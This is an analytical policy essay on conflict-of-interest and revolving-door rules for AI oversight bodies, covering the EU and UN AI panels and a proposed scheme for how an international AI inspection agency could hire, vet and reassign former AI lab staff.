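The BioMed Alliance (2024), which represents medical societies in Europe, objected to the stricter rules because it feared they would reduce the supply of highly qualified experts and lower the quality of the advice. *Management of conflicts of interest at the EMA*, from the independent French medical journal Prescrire, rejects the idea that good advice and independence conflict, and says that a tie to a company does not prove expertise. That is true, but people who have run trials of a new drug know things about it that others don't. Prescrire also overstates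 the new rules when it says that trial investigators must stay away from the whole disease for at least three years. For ordinary members, the limit after the trial ends covers only the drug they studied.

When the European Medicines Agency can't get the knowledge it needs elsewhere, it can invite someone with a disqualifying interest as an "expert witness", who gives evidence and answers questions but takes no part in the discussion or the conclusions. The company can also question the witness. A lab's engineer could explain a model to an AI regulator on the same terms, but the regulator would still need enough expertise of its own to notice what the engineer left out.

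### The two scientific panels on AI

The EU's AI Act includes conflict-of-interest rules for its scientific panel, which the Commission set up under Implementing Regulation 2025/454. The panel advises the AI Office and can send it a formal alert about a general-purpose model that may pose serious risks. Article 68 of the act requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and they must protect confidential information and each publicly declare their interests. The AI Office must run a system to prevent conflicts of interest.

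Article 68 sets no cooling-off period and no limit on shares, so much depends on how the AI Office interprets independence. A researcher who left a lab last month and kept their shares is no longer an employee but is clearly not independent by the EMA's standard. The Hopveus ruling gives the AI Office a reason to be strict. The ruling rests on a right to impartial treatment that binds every EU body, so a lab fined after an alert from the panel could probably challenge the fine if one of the experts was advising a competitor. The challenge would be weaker if the Commission had run its own tests after the alert and relied on those.

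The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a looser rule. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 by resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not join. The resolution does not exclude employees of AI companies, so in theory each of the five main developers could have two employees on the panel, for a combined quarter of the seats.

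The difference partly reflects what the panels do. The UN panel summarises research and does not recommend policies or judge individual models, so a company scientist on it does not vote on products. But its reports could influence which dangers governments take seriously, and every lab has an interest in that. The limit of two members per affiliation prevents one company from dominating, but it would not stop members from several companies agreeing that a costly safety measure was unnecessary. Disclosure tells readers about members' ties, although the experiments described earlier suggest that readers don't discount biased advice enough.

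### Where the rules fall short

These bodies' rules start too late, because they do not cover the weeks in which someone is hoping for a job offer and has a reason to please the company. The EMA requires its experts to report as soon as they intend to take a job with a company, even if they have not signed a contract, and then excludes them from all its work. UN purchasing staff have to report an offer. The EMA and the UN can learn about earlier job talks only from the person involved or the company, and both usually want to keep the talks private.

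These rules also depend on honest self-reporting. The EMA checks declarations before and after its experts take part and has a procedure for those who mislead it, but most UN bodies do less. An official could leave shares in a privately held lab off a form, and a reviewer would have no public record to check. The lab's own list of shareholders would show them, but none of the disclosure systems described here involves asking companies to confirm what their former staff still own.

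Ties to governments receive less attention than ties to companies. Sukayri notes that a conflict arises when a delegate who oversees an organisation for their country then joins its staff. UNESCO makes such delegates wait 24 months before they can be hired, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development makes them wait 12. National officials on loan to an international body have a similar conflict if they expect to return home. In AI the two kinds of tie can overlap, because a government may see a leading lab as a national asset. An official from that country could favour the lab without owning a share in it or wanting a job there.

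An organisation can also have a conflict of interest. Sukayri could not examine these conflicts fully because the UN bodies gave him too little information, and he recommended that each body map its own conflicts. An earlier UN review found that the officials who raised money from companies also checked whether those companies were suitable donors. An AI body that took funding or free computing power from the labs would have the same problem.

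## How an international AI agency could hire former lab staff

No international agency has the power to inspect AI labs, so nobody has tested a scheme for such an agency to hire former lab staff. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) points out that no multilateral body employs technical staff who could examine a lab's work. Anyone designing a scheme therefore has to draw on evidence from other regulators and judge what would carry over to AI.

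### What proposals for an agency say about staff

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and a technical body would track AI chips, monitor training and restrict some research. The two governments would supply auditors to work inside high-risk organisations. Both the country under inspection and the country that requested the visit would have to approve the inspectors of a suspected secret site.

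These provisions deal with distrust between governments. The articles on the coalition's governing bodies, research controls and inspections contain no conflict-of-interest rules for staff. A lab's former employee could inspect it while owning its shares, if both governments approved.

The related If Anyone Builds It draft treaty would rely more on the agency's own employees. Its *Article III* would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a technical secretariat, and under *Article IX* the agency would supply the auditors. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews other treaty proposals and recommends one of its own. Inspections by an international institution could reduce suspicion between states, according to a summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, but they will do so only if states trust the inspectors.

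The UN strengthened the disclosure rule for its scientific panel on AI during negotiations. A June 2025 draft of the panel's terms only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest (UN, 2025), but a July draft required it (UN, 2025). Disclosure doesn't settle what the UN should do about a conflict, however. After the panel's first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that it was still unclear how the panel's independence was secured.

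Proposals for private evaluators go further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) supports recusal for evaluators who own shares in the company under review, or whose immediate family members do. An international agency could adopt these measures, but it should also require inspectors to sell any shares in AI labs, because an inspector recused from reviewing one lab could still gain financially from judging its rivals harshly.

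### Before the first day

Suppose a researcher has tested models at lab A for four years and applies to be an inspector. She owns $2 million of vested shares in lab A, and her brother works at lab B.

She first declares her shares, any equity she has pledged to charity, her relatives' jobs and holdings, and her agreements with lab A. Because self-reporting is the weak point of most existing systems, the agency should ask lab A to confirm what she holds. This check could still fail if the lab refuses to cooperate or a relative hides an investment.

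The agency should keep her off lab B's cases while her brother works there. If she were married to a lab B employee with unvested shares, it should give her work that doesn't involve judging any lab.

Her contracts with lab A could matter as much as her shares. She may fear a lawsuit over an honest report if she has promised not to criticise the company, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from telling her new colleagues about a danger she saw there. Scher and colleagues propose cancelling such terms for whistleblowers who report treaty violations or activities that seriously risk human extinction. Their proposal wouldn't protect an inspector who wrote that a lab's tests were careless but lawful.

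Before a former lab employee starts work, the agency should require a written release from her old lab. The release would cancel any promise not to criticise the company and let her share safety information with the agency, while still protecting ordinary trade secrets. She should also give up any right to return to her old job, since an inspector with a guaranteed job at a lab is in effect only on leave from it. The lab could still informally promise to take her back, and there would be no written record of that promise.

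She then sells her shares in every lab so that she cannot profit from her decisions, although selling them will not change her opinion of lab A. If lab A's rules prevent a quick sale, she can agree on a fixed price with an independent buyer on her first day, as Ian Hogarth did in Britain.

The tax bill could deter her from taking the job. American federal officials can defer tax on a forced sale, but staff of an international agency can't. At the 25% tax rate used earlier, she owes $500,000 at once. Invested at 5% a year, that money would have earned her about $108,000 over a four-year post. The agency could pay her the $108,000, but that would be hard to justify to lower-paid colleagues. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts base pay for senior technical staff at the EU AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000. It would be better for the treaty to require member states to give the agency's staff the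 same deferral as their own officials.

### Assigning her work

When the agency hires someone from lab A, it keeps her off that lab's cases for a fixed period to limit the effect of loyalty to old colleagues. Existing rules range from one year for American federal employees to three years for the European Medicines Agency's experts, and no study establishes which is better. Either period could fail if she helps lab A indirectly, by being strict with its rivals or by designing a general test that suits its models.

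An agency could make biased inspections harder by using mixed teams. A team of four could include two former employees of different labs, neither of them the lab under inspection, and two people who have never worked at a lab. Someone outside the team would then repeat some of the tests without seeing the team's conclusions. Repeating the tests also helps guard against an inspector who goes easy on a lab that might later hire them, a problem that barring inspectors from inspecting their former employers does not address.

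The evidence for these measures is indirect. Moody's had a separate team correct its ratings, but Kempf's study of the company did not test whether the corrections made analysts less biased. Mixed teams can also fail because their members think alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva about "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and lab staff, which could leave both groups with similar ideas about which risks matter. One of the two outsiders on each team should therefore come from another field, such as aviation safety or hospital investigations.

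To catch leaks and early job talks, the researcher also logs conversations with lab staff about inspections or jobs, and the agency records who opens each confidential file. If a lab's recruiter approaches her, she reports it that day and stops working on that lab's cases. She could still talk on a private phone and leave the conversation out of the log. The agency should exclude ordinary social contact from the log, because recording every dinner with a former colleague would make the few contacts that matter hard to find.

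### How many inspectors remain eligible

Suppose the agency has 40 technical staff, 20 of whom came from five labs. The table shows how many may inspect lab A under each recusal period. The first two rows for each mix assume all the former lab staff joined at launch, directly from their labs. The "steady turnover" rows assume each of them stays for four years and a quarter are replaced each year.

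| Where the 20 came from | Time | One-year recusal | Three-year recusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from each lab | First year | 36 | 36 |
| Four from each lab | Second and third years | 40 | 36 |
| Four from each lab | Steady turnover | 39 | 37 |
| 16 from lab A, one from each other lab | First year | 24 | 24 |
| 16 from lab A, one from each other lab | Second and third years | 40 | 24 |
| 16 from lab A, one from each other lab | Steady turnover | 36 | 28 |

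Even in the worst case, 24 people could inspect lab A. That is enough for six teams of four, but the mixed-team rule makes those teams harder to form.

Suppose the 40 staff form ten teams, two for each lab, so that one can inspect and the other can check its work. If the agency recruits four people from each lab, every team can have two former lab employees from different labs, neither of them the lab under inspection. If 16 of the 20 recruits instead come from lab A, the two teams that inspect lab A need all four recruits from other labs. Everyone with lab experience on the eight teams that inspect lab A's rivals would then have come from lab A.

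The agency can keep the mixed-team rule only if no lab supplies more than eight of the 20 recruits. If eight come from lab A and three from each of the other labs, each team assigned to a rival lab has one former lab A employee and one person from a third lab. The agency should hire at most eight people from any one lab, and preferably fewer, because people fall ill and resign.

The agency also needs to check its staffing in each speciality separately. If only four staff can test for biological weapons risks and three of them came from lab A, just one can test lab A's models in the first year, and nobody can check that person's work.

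If the agency recruits evenly from the labs, a three-year recusal leaves at least 36 people eligible to work on each lab. The agency also loses little inside knowledge if technical secrets go out of date as fast as in the earlier example. They would lose most of their value within the first year, and after that the agency would mainly use the recruit's skill in testing models. Three years is therefore reasonable if the agency can limit the number of recruits from each lab, though the effect on loyalty is a matter of judgement.

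### Leaving for another lab

After four years, the researcher receives an offer from lab C, which she has inspected. Before joining, she takes six months' paid leave, during which she has no access to new confidential information. She also may not contact the agency on lab C's behalf for two years. These rules limit leaks and lobbying, but do little to remove the temptation to please lab C while she is still an inspector.

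UN bodies struggle to enforce such rules because staff regulations don't bind people who have left. An AI agency could put the obligation on the labs instead. Member states would bar their labs from employing or paying a former inspector until her leave ends, and would fine any lab that did. She could still work for a lab outside the treaty, or a lab inside it could pay her through a consultancy. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring where researchers in restricted fields work, and the agency could likewise keep a register of its former inspectors' jobs for two years.

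Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. The agency could similarly pay departing staff to teach published testing methods at a university during their leave.

### Who investigates a breach

An ethics panel is meant to stop the agency from hiding a scandal to protect its reputation. It should be able to read declarations, contact logs and file records, question staff, and publish its findings without the director-general's permission. Publication matters because, according to Kalkar and colleagues, disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of evaluators who work inside labs.

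*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a different kind of panel, to judge AI companies' answers about who controls their systems. Its test of independence, based on who can remove members and who pays them, also applies to an ethics panel. In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China appoint the head of the technical body, can dismiss that person, and set the budget. If those governments also controlled the ethics panel, its members would have reason to hesitate over a complaint that an inspector had favoured an American lab.

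Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, offers a partial model for protecting an ethics panel. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years. The trustees serve fixed terms and must agree before a board member's contract can end early. An ethics panel could have similar protection if member states paid its first six years' budget in advance. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, and member states could likewise let a panel that had embarrassed them run out of money.

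The panel should review cases without waiting for complaints, since no lab will report an inspector for being too lenient. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an oversight body check a mix of random cases, high-stakes cases and credible complaints. The random cases offer the best chance of finding excessive leniency. The panel also needs to understand how labs pay people. Wei and colleagues recommend training government ethics offices in AI for this reason.

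### Other ways to get the expertise

If the agency refused to hire anyone from a lab, its staff would have no loyalty to a former lab employer, but they could still hope for a lab job later. The agency would also have to go without people who know which records labs keep. Kalkar and colleagues note that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps with both lab staff and the evaluators labs hire under contract. The agency would therefore have to exclude those contractors too, or accept people with much the same ties.

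The agency needs only a small part of the industry's workforce. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that the top AI companies have 5,000 researchers, so 20 recruits would be 0.4% of them. They think that probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, so recruiting from that group would be much harder. But an inspector needs to be able to test a frontier model, and can do that without being able to lead the team that builds one.

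Using lab staff only as advisers would cost less and attract eminent people. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN chose the 40 members of its scientific panel from more than 2,600 candidates. Those candidates applied to summarise research, which doesn't show that they would leave their jobs to inspect labs. But advisers who still work for a lab have a stronger conflict of interest than former employees who have sold their shares, and the agency couldn't safely show these advisers a rival's secrets.

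Training people internally would give the agency more control but would take time. If new staff need two years of training and leave after four, only half are trained at any moment, so the agency would need to employ 40 people to have 20 trained inspectors. A salary of $150,000 is roughly the middle of the range that *Regulating AI Agents* gives for senior technical roles at the UK AI Security Institute. At that salary, the 20 trainees would cost $3 million a year. Labs could then hire the inspectors away just as they became useful. Trainees would also need practice on current models, and if they got it by working inside labs, they would form some of the ties that the programme was meant to avoid.

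Hiring from labs is the fastest way to start, but the agency should train its own staff from the first year so that it can gradually reduce the share who come from labs.

### Would strict rules drive talent away?

Revolving-door and conflict-of-interest rules would deter some people from joining the agency. Utility commissioners had less expertise in American states with revolving-door laws than in those without, although the states may have differed in other ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that many AI experts hold shares in frontier companies, so excluding all shareholders could leave too few qualified auditors. This is a strong argument against rejecting everyone who has ever owned lab shares, but a weaker one against making recruits sell them.

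Pay is a large obstacle even without conflict-of-interest rules. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, senior technical staff in the labs' European offices typically earn between $241,000 and $422,000 before equity, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK institute. Someone who left a $422,000 lab job for a $175,000 institute job would lose $988,000 in salary over four years. Six months of leave on the public salary would cost them another $123,500, an eighth as much.

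Selling her shares could cost the researcher more than either. If her $2 million of shares doubled after the sale, she would miss a $2 million gain. The agency should still require the sale, because no other measure removes such a large personal stake in its decisions. It should make the job more attractive in other ways. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, offers research engineers and other technical staff between $200,000 and $340,000. If member states exempted agency salaries from income tax, as they do for many international bodies, a salary of $175,000 would be worth as much as $250,000 taxed at 30%.

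### Is every former lab employee partial?

Research on other regulators gives mixed evidence on whether people hired from industry are more lenient. Lawyers at a securities regulator who had come from private law firms were no more lenient than their colleagues, although the sample was small. Australian nursing-home inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. The agency should therefore be more careful about appointing a former lab executive to lead it than about hiring a former test engineer.

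Kalkar and colleagues argue that neutral evaluators can have opinions about AI, as long as those opinions don't determine their findings in advance. To check for this, the agency could borrow a method from forensic laboratories, which test their staff with simulated cases. It could mix models with planted faults into its normal work without telling the inspectors which ones they are.

If the 20 former lab employees and their 20 colleagues were each tested on five planted faults, the agency would have 100 results for each group. That would give it about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one group found 90% of the faults and the other 75%. It would need somewhat more cases because results from the same inspector are not independent. The test could take a year or two, whereas comparing ordinary decisions might take decades. A difference between the groups could reflect skill as well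 as bias. An inspector who finds every planted fault might also still be lenient with a real lab where they hope to work.

Mehta would give less weight to hours of testing by less independent evaluators. With a weight of 0.5, 100 hours of testing by a former employee would count as 50. This would help the agency judge how much more testing a model needs, but it wouldn't reveal a fault that the former employee chose not to report.

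### What about loyalty to a home state?

Rules about companies don't cover influence from governments, which governments are already worried about. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the UN appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The Inquirer reported that a US representative refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

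The agency should allow no more than two people of the same nationality on a team of four, rather than bar inspectors from companies in their own country. A bar would not work because all five main developers are American. If 15 of the 20 former lab staff were American, none of those 15 could inspect any of the five. The agency should also pay all its inspectors itself and forbid governments to top up their salaries.

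If governments could approve each inspection team, they could protect themselves from hostile inspectors, but they could also help a lab avoid a strict one. An American lab could ask its government to reject an inspector who had embarrassed the lab. Member states should instead approve a list of inspectors once a year, and the agency should draw each team at random from the eligible inspectors on that list. A government could still keep someone off the list, but it would have to do so before it knew which lab that person would inspect.

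Mehta also warns that a government could use safety reports to spy on labs or punish those out of political favour, and wants legal limits on how officials use the information. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues needs such limits because its technical body would have to give the United States and China all the information it received. An inspector loyal to either government would therefore have little need to leak the agency's files to it.
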